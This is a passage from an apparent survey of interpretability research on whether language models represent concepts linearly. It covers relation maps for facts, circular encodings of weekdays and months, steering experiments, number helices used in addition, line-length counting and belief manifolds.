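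The map can also miss capitals that the model knows. The 88 per cent comes from only eight countries, and the map got seven of them right. In a separate test, Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model named both correctly. The map recovered 12 of the 22 capitals. It got seven of the nine countries from the original dataset but only five of the 13 that they had added, which appear less often in text. It gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan. It is therefore too broad to say that the relation between country and capital is linear, even for this one model.

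High scores also need checking, because both studies compare only the first token of the answer. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps for presidents' birth years and election years first scored 100 per cent because both the map and the model had produced only the space before the year. The corrected scores were 74 and 79 per cent. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the map could often match it without any information about which university it was.

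### How often the facts occur in training

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training data. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same training sequence. They built the maps for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B at eight stages of training, and for GPT-J at the end of training. They judged the maps by how often edits succeeded rather than by faithfulness, because early in training a model may give the same answer to everything, which makes a high faithfulness score too easy to get.

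The success rate correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Relations whose pairs occurred together more than about 1,000 times on average had nearly perfect maps in OLMo-7B. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It did not matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Of five relations that Merullo and colleagues single out, the largest city of a country ended with one of the best maps, and the CEO of a company with one of the worst.

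This result predicts where linear maps will fail, but it does not establish that frequency is the cause. Merullo and colleagues also found better maps for relations on which the model was more accurate, so frequency, accuracy and linearity all rise together. They describe their thresholds as consistent but not exclusive, so some rarer relations had good maps too.

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between joint occurrences and faithfulness, and 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. Part of the difference may be because they counted whole documents and measured faithfulness instead of edits. Still, if the object's frequency predicts the result at least as well, joint occurrence may not be the important quantity.

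Rohweder and colleagues propose salience instead, meaning how readily the subject alone evokes the answer. They built a similar map from the neutral prompt "France is known for", which names no relation, and checked where the model's answer to the real question ranked among all tokens. The typical rank was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for CEOs. Across 28 relations, this measure of salience correlated with faithfulness at 0.74.

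The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the neutral map is itself a linear readout of activations for the same subjects. If an answer is absent from those activations or present only in a non-linear form, both maps will miss it. Rohweder and colleagues therefore also let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the correct answer appeared. This measure agreed moderately well with the neutral map, at 0.57 over 14 relations. To separate frequency from salience more cleanly, researchers could add texts about randomly selected little-known companies and their CEOs to the training data until the pairs passed Merullo and colleagues' threshold. If the model learned those CEOs but the map still missed them, frequency would not be sufficient.

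### Other linear maps, other layers

Hernandez and colleagues conclude from the CEO result that the model must use a more complicated, non-linear method. Lee and colleagues more cautiously list such relations under "representation not found". The measurement version is the claim that some linear function works, and an average of eight Jacobians is only one candidate. Hernandez and colleagues also tried other linear methods on CEOs, including a regression trained on eight examples, and none exceeded 6 per cent. But eight examples are far too few to find the best matrix with millions of entries.

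For other relations, a better search has already found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation for a sentence alone, the probabilities the model gives when it is also asked a question about the sentence, such as which tense it is in. They also introduced a check for trivial successes, because a probe that ignores the activation can predict the model's answer perfectly if that answer is the same for every sentence.

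Their method suits questions with a few fixed answers, such as "past", "present" and "future". It can't easily settle the case of CEOs, because nearly every company has a different one. A probe with one output per name would have no training examples for the names in the test set. Capitals are just as unique, though, so this difficulty doesn't explain why the Jacobian map succeeds for capitals and fails for CEOs. A fair test would need a model that knows thousands of CEOs, so that researchers could fit a matrix on most companies and test it on the rest.

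Even if that matrix failed, the result would hold only for the layer and token that Hernandez and colleagues tested. At the final layer, a model that names the right CEO must give the first token of the name a larger dot product with λ(x) than any other token, so a linear readout of that token exists there by construction. Their experiments are evidence only against a linear readout at the company's name, before the later layers run.

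## Days of the week arranged in a circle

Because the days of the week repeat, a model can't use one kind of linear representation, in which adding the same vector to any day's activation gives the next day's. Adding that vector seven times to the activation for Monday would have to give Monday again, so the vector would have to be zero, and every day would have the same activation. A circle avoids this problem because each step to the next day can be a seventh of a turn, and seven of those lead back to the start.

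Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in language models and argued that each is a single feature with two dimensions. They needed a criterion to distinguish such a feature from two unrelated one-dimensional features, which also span a plane.

### When two dimensions belong to one feature

Their criterion asks whether a feature can be split. Take a feature that assigns a point in a plane to every input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates divides it into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

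- The parts are statistically independent, which makes the feature separable. The latitude and longitude of the places in a text could be an example.
- The inputs fall into groups that never overlap, and one group needs fewer dimensions than the whole. This makes the feature a mixture. "Breed of dog" is an example if every breed has its own direction and only one breed is present at a time.

A feature that allows neither split is irreducible. A circle is not separable because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position, and this remains true however the circle is rotated.

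Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b (how much one reveals about the other), at the rotation where it is smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line:

M = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] ), with ε = 0.1.

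Here f is the point in the plane, and v and c define the line. An irreducible feature should have high mutual information and a low mixture index.

For seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle, the mutual information is never below 1.95 bits. No band contains more than two of the points, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for a continuous circle. The scores can therefore separate a circle from a cross or a line, but they barely separate seven points from a continuous circle.

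### Circles among the autoencoder's directions

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues started from the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could describe a circle with two directions, but both would be active for nearly every point, and training penalises this. The penalty is smaller if the autoencoder learns many directions around the circle and uses one or a few at a time. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped similar directions into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the result along the axes on which the points varied most.

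They found days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, each arranged in order around a circle, and found days and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. These ranks are high, but someone still had to look at the plots to identify the circles.

Mendel (2024) argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the order of the days is more interesting than the fact that they share a subspace. Seven points always fit into six dimensions, and similar words are expected to have similar vectors. But seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so the calendar order would occur by chance once in 360 times. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. Engels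 and colleagues looked at several planes per cluster, which makes a coincidence more likely, but not nearly enough to explain both circles.

Such circles may be rare. In a comment on Mendel's post, a researcher on the study wrote that the team had looked at about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, and only the days and the months seemed clearly interesting. The method could have missed others, particularly shapes that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. But the study is not evidence that most features have several dimensions.

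### Changing the day inside the model

A circle in a plot need not play any part in what the model writes. Engels and colleagues therefore gave the models simple calendar problems, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", with every combination of starting point and distance up to one full cycle. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
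|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles and still does no better than guessing, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers changed the starting day inside the network. They reduced the activations at the day's token to the five axes of greatest variation and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with the days in calendar order. To turn Monday into Thursday, they wrote Thursday's position on the circle into the activation and set everything else in it to its average over all prompts. They compared this with replacing all five axes with their values from a prompt about Thursday, replacing the layer's whole activation at that token with the one from that prompt, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, the circle intervention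 changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with Thursday's, and usually more than replacing the five axes. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

This is good evidence that a small subspace carries the day, but weaker evidence for a circle. The averages for seven days differ in at most six dimensions. If the five axes held nothing but differences between days, a linear map from them could place the days around a circle in almost any order. For an order chosen at random it would still account for five sixths of the variance on average. (For the months, the corresponding figure is only five elevenths.)

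Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem. The autoencoder had found its plane in Mistral's layer 8 without day labels, and a linear map from two dimensions can do little to reorder seven points. Intervening on this plane favored the new answer over the old one by 2.01 in log-odds, or about 7 to 1. Intervening on the fitted circle gave 2.58, or about 13 to 1. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave 2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect.

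Engels and colleagues also tested positions inside and outside the circle, where no real day lies, and mapped which answer the model scored highest at each. If a single direction encoded the day, the map would show parallel stripes, one for each answer. They conclude from the map that Mistral encodes the day in the angle around the circle.

### Multidimensional but linear

Chris Olah answered in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a circle can be perfectly linear. His definition requires features to add and scale, but allows them to have more than one dimension. Points on the circle may stand for different days, with each day represented more strongly further from the centre along its own ray. The definition does restrict the geometry, because a change of meaning has to be a change of angle.

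Engels and colleagues accept the point in a footnote. They call their circles linear because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. This is not quite Olah's sense of "linear", which requires representations to add and scale, and points in a plane need not do either. The plots from Engels and colleagues do suggest scaling, because the axis of greatest variation was usually a kind of intensity, which made the whole figure look like a cone.

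Two years later, *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether text and day contribute separate vectors that add together. The researchers took 32,799 short web excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, and made six more versions of each by swapping in the other days. If the vectors add, changing the text should shift all seven points by the same vector. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Subtracting the average of the seven versions from each reduced the scatter to 0.23. If the scatter had been independent noise, it would have fallen only to about 0.60. Addition therefore describes Llama-3.1-8B's weekday activations well, though not exactly, and some texts also enlarged or shrank the whole arrangement.

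The circle therefore bears on the versions of the hypothesis as follows:

| Version | Result for the days of the week |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional | Refuted, if "day of the week" is one feature |
| Subspace | Survives if the stated limit is at least two dimensions |
| Unembedding and embedding | Cannot hold for "one day later", in any model |
| Measurement | Survives, since a linear map reads out the position on the circle |
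| Intervention | Fails for "one day later", but may hold for "make it Tuesday" |
| Additive | Survives if a feature may contribute a vector from a plane |

The first row depends on what we require of a direction. If we project seven points on a circle onto a slightly tilted line, they land in seven different places, so a single number can identify the day. But the order along the line would be something like Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, and no order along a line puts every day next to both of its neighbours.

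Adding a single vector may still change any day to Tuesday when the days lie on a circle, because a long enough vector towards Tuesday outweighs the original day. On an ideal circle where the angle determines the day, a vector 2.3 times as long as the radius is enough to move every other day into Tuesday's sector.

### Steering around the ring

If meaning changes with the angle, a researcher who wants to change a model's activation from Monday to Thursday should perhaps move it around the circle. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's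 average output probabilities, which also form a circle because the model gives its answer's neighbouring days most of the remaining probability. Distances along the two curves were almost proportional, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.89 when they used straight-line distances between activations instead.

They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points between one day's average and another's, following either the curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the line, the answer jumped, and near the middle, words that were not days sometimes became more likely than any day. A score for how much the outputs differed from the model's normal ones averaged 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line. They also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve.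 The resulting path resembled the activation curve (R² = 0.77) much more than a straight line did (0.42).

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the well-known failures of steering vectors come from treating a curved geometry as flat. The evidence from the days of the week doesn't establish this, because the straight and curved paths end at the same average activation for Thursday. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can use the straight path just as well.

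Olah's kind of linearity also predicts the jump. Suppose the days lie on an ideal circle, where the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives its strength. Tuesday and Wednesday take up two thirds of the arc from Monday to Thursday, but only 29 per cent of the straight line, where their strength is between 22 and 36 per cent of normal. An observer moving along the line would see Monday fade, Tuesday and Wednesday appear briefly in competition with other words, and then Thursday appear. The experiment refutes the idea that the midpoint between two days' activations must represent the day between them, but it doesn't count against the additive version with a two-dimensional feature.

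### Seven states with little between them

Olah said that finding "midnight on Tuesday" represented between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour treating a circle as one multidimensional feature rather than a set of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral 7B, where phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday.

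Gupta and colleagues measured the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B. If the circle tracked time continuously through the week, each hour would span about 2 degrees, and a time near midnight would be about 25 degrees from noon the same day. In sentences that gave a day and a clock time, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represents the hour along an axis almost perpendicular to the circle.

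The steering test provides stronger evidence. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the researchers moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards the next or previous day. On a seven-day clock, half the distance between neighbouring days corresponds to 12 hours, but the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the direction that separates late from early, with its component along the ring removed, moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the small change was not due to the size of the intervention.

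Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers wrote sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly each favoured one day. As the wording approached an even split, the activations moved inwards by 21 to 27 per cent but stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest day's ray, as before. When the wording favoured the other day, most of them switched to its ray. An average over many sentences would have shown the activations moving smoothly from one day to the other, although hardly any did so for a single sentence. The clearest evidence comes from days two or three apart, because the two groups overlap too much for neighbouring days to distinguish a switch from a smooth change.

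Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states, which they call spokes, arranged in a circle. They moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. Small steps had little effect near a day and much more between days, as if the model were switching from one state to another. The effect between days was 3.7 times as large as at a day in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL.

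The sensitivity results are harder to interpret than the steering result. Averaged over steps in all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so the spokes are faint in Llama and missing in GPT-2 XL. The task of naming one of seven days could also sharpen the borders between them, even if the activations in between mean something. The pattern weakened but did not vanish when the researchers excluded the names of days from the output. They concede that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity indicates where real activations lie.

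None of this contradicts the measurements of Wurgaft and colleagues. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, their summary for a wider public, describes seven clusters in a circle in both the activations and the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer at layer 28 of 32, where a small change passes almost directly into the output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but moved the starting day at layer 2, and the output changed in steps rather than smoothly. Smooth steering near the output is therefore poor evidence that the model uses intermediate values.

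### August plus six is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates six months after August by adding six and eight to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It doesn't start at August and turn six months around a circle, which would be the obvious way to compute with one. Engels and colleagues had called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in their calendar tasks.

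They located the addition by searching for subspaces that they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. At the last token of the prompt, the starting month and the number of months are still represented separately just before the second half of layer 18, which processes each token by itself. Immediately after it, there is a subspace for the result, and swapping that subspace changes the answer as predicted in nearly every case. The same layer performs the addition for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. However, a search at that position did not reliably find the answers arranged in a circle until layers 22 to 25.

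The strongest evidence comes from swapping results between tasks. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it gets such questions right. Inserting results from month questions into a sum made the model give the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting those where it added a stray 100 (114 for 14). A month question whose sum was 9 and one whose sum was 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. A circle of twelve months has only one place for September, so the model must be using something else at this stage. When the model had got the month question wrong, the inserted result still produced the right sum in 63 per cent of cases, so in those cases the error came later, when the model converted the sum to a month.

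The addition itself uses circles based on the decimal system. The researchers found pairs of directions on which sums repeat with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and none with a period of 7 or 12. Most of that layer's contribution to the addition comes from 28 neurons. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the same part of the layer reduced it only to 86. The researchers could also steer calendar answers with these number circles, but only after multiplying the normal radius by ten, so that result is weaker evidence.

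Feucht and colleagues do find the circle of weekdays at the token for the starting day, where Engels and colleagues had intervened. The two findings are consistent if the circle encodes the day in the question and later layers use it to look up that day's number. Engels and colleagues showed that changing the circle changes the answer, but not that the model calculates by rotating it. The two studies also used slightly different models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and only questions that count forwards.

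### One feature or seven

Because there are only seven days, one-dimensional features might still explain the circle. Perhaps the model has no "day of the week" feature, only separate features for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, each with its own direction and strength. Olah's account allows this. No ray on a continuous circle is special, so describing the circle would take infinitely many one-dimensional features. If the model uses only seven rays, seven features are enough. The sentences about uncertain flights fit this explanation well, since doubt shortened a day's vector without turning it much.

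Giving each day its own feature would restore a one-dimensional account of "it is Tuesday" but not of "day of the week", and it would leave the calendar order unexplained. If superposition fully explained the geometry, the vectors would overlap only because there are too few dimensions, and which ones overlapped would carry no meaning. On the circle, the vectors of neighbouring days have a cosine of about 0.62, and those of more distant days have negative cosines. The order may come from the training text, where neighbouring days are mentioned together more often, but then the seven features are related in a way that a list of them doesn't record.

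The steering test with clock times cannot distinguish between the two accounts. It shows that the space between days doesn't encode the hour, which would be true whether the days were seven unrelated features or seven values of one two-dimensional feature. A better test would use the sum of the vectors for Monday and Wednesday, measured from the centre of the circle. In the plane of the circle, this sum points at Tuesday and is about 1.25 times as long as Tuesday's own vector. The seven averages can also differ in up to four further dimensions, where the sum need not resemble Tuesday's vector.

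A researcher could add the full vectors for Monday and Wednesday to an average activation at an early layer, then ask the model which day it is. If later layers use the angle in the circle's plane, the model should answer "Tuesday". If they have a separate detector for each day that also uses the other dimensions, "Monday" and "Wednesday" should both become more likely and "Tuesday" should not. The experiment can be run on all seven pairs of days that are two apart, and adding only the part of the vectors outside the plane would be a control. If the model clearly favored "Tuesday", it would be misleading to call the days seven independent features, because two of them together would produce a third.

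Engels and colleagues' map of answers cannot settle this, because they held everything outside the plane at its average, so Monday plus Wednesday and a strong Tuesday were the same point. But they also found that changing the activation only within the plane moved the answer nearly as far as changing the whole activation, which makes "Tuesday" the more likely outcome. In the sentences about flights, however, Llama did not form such a sum by itself. When a sentence named two days that were two apart, the activation was near one of them, not the day between.

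## Curved representations of numbers and beliefs

Any n activations lie in a subspace of at most n − 1 dimensions, if the subspace is allowed to miss the origin, because n − 1 vectors are enough to get from one activation to all the others. If a model has one activation for each day of the week, the seven activations fit into six dimensions however the model arranges them. Even 100 random vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 would fit into a 99-dimensional subspace of a model's 4,096 dimensions.

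Linear readouts are just as easy to find when a probe has enough weights. For example, the function 5 − 3x + 4y assigns the arbitrary labels 5, 2 and 9 to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively.

Any 100 points fit in a flat space of 99 dimensions, so no arrangement of 100 numbers could falsify the subspace version of the hypothesis unless someone sets a limit well below 99. If 150 vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the best six dimensions would hold only 6/149, or 4 per cent, of their variance, so finding 95 per cent there would be meaningful evidence. A stricter test is to fit the subspace to some of the values and check whether the others also lie in it.

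Lee and colleagues count the spiral on which some models place numbers as a counterexample to linearity, and count as support the latitudes that a linear probe can read. But a spiral, like the circle of weekdays, can satisfy their own formula. Such a curve refutes the one-dimensional version of the claim if the concept is a single feature, and refutes the subspace version only if the curve needs more dimensions than that version's limit allows.

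### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a sum of fixed vectors with the weights

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term moves along a line, and each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. A line plus a circle makes a helix, so the whole combination is called a helix too. One of the nine terms, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a, so the fitted points need at most eight dimensions.

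To test the fit, they ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted one for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer:

| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Its nine axes of greatest variation | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
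| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

The polynomial is also a curve with nine terms, so the helix's advantage in addition comes from its shape. The helix kept its advantage over the nine axes on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. These two controls rule out the trivial kind of success described in the dimension argument. But in multiplication the helix did worse than the nine axes, so the activations probably contain other structure too.

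A straight number line can fit a model's activations with an R² close to 1 and still be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, but adding on that line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are independent, the sum of two readings has a typical error of about 2.2 and rounds to the right answer only about 18 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the measured accuracy.

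GPT-J's mistakes also fit the circles better than a line. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46 per cent were ten too low and 28 per cent were ten too high. A noisy number line would mostly produce errors of one or two, whereas a circle with a period of ten preserves the last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the step that does this. The evidence for the a + b helix is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

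As with the weekdays, adding a fixed vector can't turn every number's representation into the next number's, but multiplying by a fixed matrix and then adding a fixed vector can. One could also treat the helix as several features, with one dimension each for size and parity and two for each of three circles.

### Counting characters in a line

A language model that continues text with a fixed line width has to predict where each line breaks, although its input contains no character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for the model's representation of the number of characters since the last line break.

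A linear probe after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, which most studies would report as a linear representation. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. The two findings are compatible because a curve can bend in five directions while advancing steadily in a sixth.

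The model uses these six dimensions. Removing them made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also edited the activation at the end of a 42-character line, replacing the average for the true character count with the average for another count. Making this replacement within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The model's attention heads compare the character count with the line width by taking a dot product, and the extra dimensions help with this comparison. If the count and width were each represented by a single number, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 45 would give 2,250 on a 50-character line and 4,500 on a 100-character line, where the end is much further away. No single threshold on the product would detect the end of the line at every width.

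Now suppose that each character rotates a vector by 2 degrees, and that the head rotates the width's vector back by 10 degrees. The dot product is then cos(2° × (width − 5 − count)), which peaks five characters before the end of the line at any width. The peak is broad, since the cosine is still 0.77 when the count is 20 characters away, but a curve that bends through more dimensions can make it narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that align the two curves in this way, with different offsets.

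The last step is linear again. The model represents the characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues say that an equally valid way to describe the curve is with ten features, through which they first found it. The features come from a model related to the sparse autoencoder. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at once. Adding up the ten feature vectors reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks. The additive version therefore still holds with ten one-dimensional features, but the explanation is more complicated.

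### Beliefs about a normal distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a model's beliefs, meaning the probability distributions it infers from the prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers, such as 533, 460, 689, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. They collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500. Each set of activations formed a smooth curve.

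Linear probes could still tell the nine means apart, with an accuracy of 87 per cent at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. Sarfati and colleagues infer curvature partly because a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 is less accurate on pairs of higher means. But accuracy could also fall if the means lay on a straight line. If the probe keeps its threshold between 300 and 350, it classifies both 600 and 650 as 350 and is right 50 per cent of the time. The test can distinguish a curve from a straight line only if the threshold is adjusted for each pair.

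Their steering experiment is better evidence. They moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the spread of the predictions was much larger than the intended 100. Steering along a smooth curve through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

This result was not inevitable. If the model's predictions were exactly normal, the log-probability of a number y would be −(y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The average of the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 would be

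−[(y − 300)² + (y − 700)²]/(4σ²) = −(y − 500)²/(2σ²) − 200²/(2σ²).

The last term is the same for every y, so it cancels. Because log-odds are linear in the final embedding vector, the midpoint of the straight line would give a mean of 500 with an unchanged spread. The extra spread must come from a departure from this ideal, perhaps non-normal tails or the normalisation step before the output. The experiment is evidence about how Llama-3.2 represents these beliefs, but representations of beliefs about a mean don't have to be curved.

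"Leaving the manifold" here means only leaving the curve for a standard deviation of 100. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's own predictions spread widely before they settled, so a broad prediction is not in itself abnormal for the model.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of mean and standard deviation add. They predicted the activation for a new combination of the two by adding the change along one curve to the change along the other. The predictions differed clearly from the measured averages, so the additive version of the claim fails if "mean" and "standard deviation" are the features.

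Other features might rescue it, as "mine" did for the Othello board. Multiplying out the log-probability gives

(μ/σ²)·y − (1/(2σ²))·y² + constant.

An ideal final embedding could therefore be a sum of two fixed vectors, one scaled by μ/σ² and the other by 1/σ². Raising the mean by 100 would then move the embedding four times as far at σ = 100 as at σ = 200, so the effects of mean and standard deviation would not add up even in an ideal model. Sarfati and colleagues could test μ/σ² and 1/σ² as features instead, using the averages they already have. If these features also fail, the case against addition will be stronger.

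### Testing one shape against another

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) try to predict a curve's geometry from the concept it represents, rather than naming the curve after seeing it, which is easy. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues on a colour wheel. Each feature in a text contributes a vector to the model's representation. The vector's length gives the feature's strength, and its direction depends on the feature's value.

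Their first assumption is that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. If so, years should lie along an open curve and hues along a loop. But continuity places no constraint on a finite list of separate values, so for such a list the assumption only rules out two values sharing a direction.

The second, more substantive assumption is that the cosine similarity between the directions for two nearby values depends only on the distance d between the values, as some function g(d²). The difference between these two unit vectors has squared length 2 − 2g(d²). For small d, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the difference has length about d·√(−2g′(0)). Adding up many small steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to the distance between the values, however the curve bends.

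Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99). For years, colours and dates, they also compared distances along the curve with distances between the values. Numbers in GPT-J would be a harder case, because Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a sharp jump between 99 and 100. Someone could account for the jump by defining a new distance that puts 99 far from 100, so a test of Modell and colleagues' theory has to define the distance in advance.

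Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare rival shapes. Each shape implies a set of ideal distances. For example, 31 December is next to 1 January on a circle but at the opposite end of a line. For each shape, they fit the linear map from activations to three dimensions that best reproduces the ideal distances, then measure the error on held-out points.

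They tested how well seven shapes, including lines, circles and separate clusters, fit activations for dates, durations and times of day. The scores were often close, so they repeated the comparison on many splits of the data and accepted a shape as the best only if it scored significantly better than every other. The best-fitting shape could change with the question even when the dates in the text stayed the same.

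This test compares rival shapes, which a single probe does not do, but it shows only which shape a linear map extracts best. Different linear maps can project the same helix onto a circle or a line. The result also depends on which data the researchers hold out. If they hold out sentences but train on all seven weekdays, a map can put the days into almost any shape, and new sentences about the same days will fit it. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this by holding out some values entirely.

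Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the subspaces they had found, and the models answered worse. The same amount of noise in random subspaces made hardly any difference. The models evidently use these subspaces, but the test would give the same result if the subspaces held the dates in some other shape.

### Circles from word statistics

Shapes like these can arise without any computation that needs them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

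M = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))],

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate M. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for two months, M depends only on the time between them, and text from Wikipedia roughly bears this out. They prove that with enough dimensions, the coordinates of the months' vectors are then sines and cosines of the time of year.

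A smaller example with four seasons shows how this works. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.1 for opposites. After we subtract the average vector, the seasons differ along three axes and have these positions:

| Season | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.67 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| Autumn | −0.67 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.67 | −0.16 |

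The first two axes arrange the months in a ring in calendar order and account for 95 per cent of the variance, while the third adds a ripple. A sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so the same kind of statistics produces an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in the activations of large language models, although their proof covers only word embeddings.

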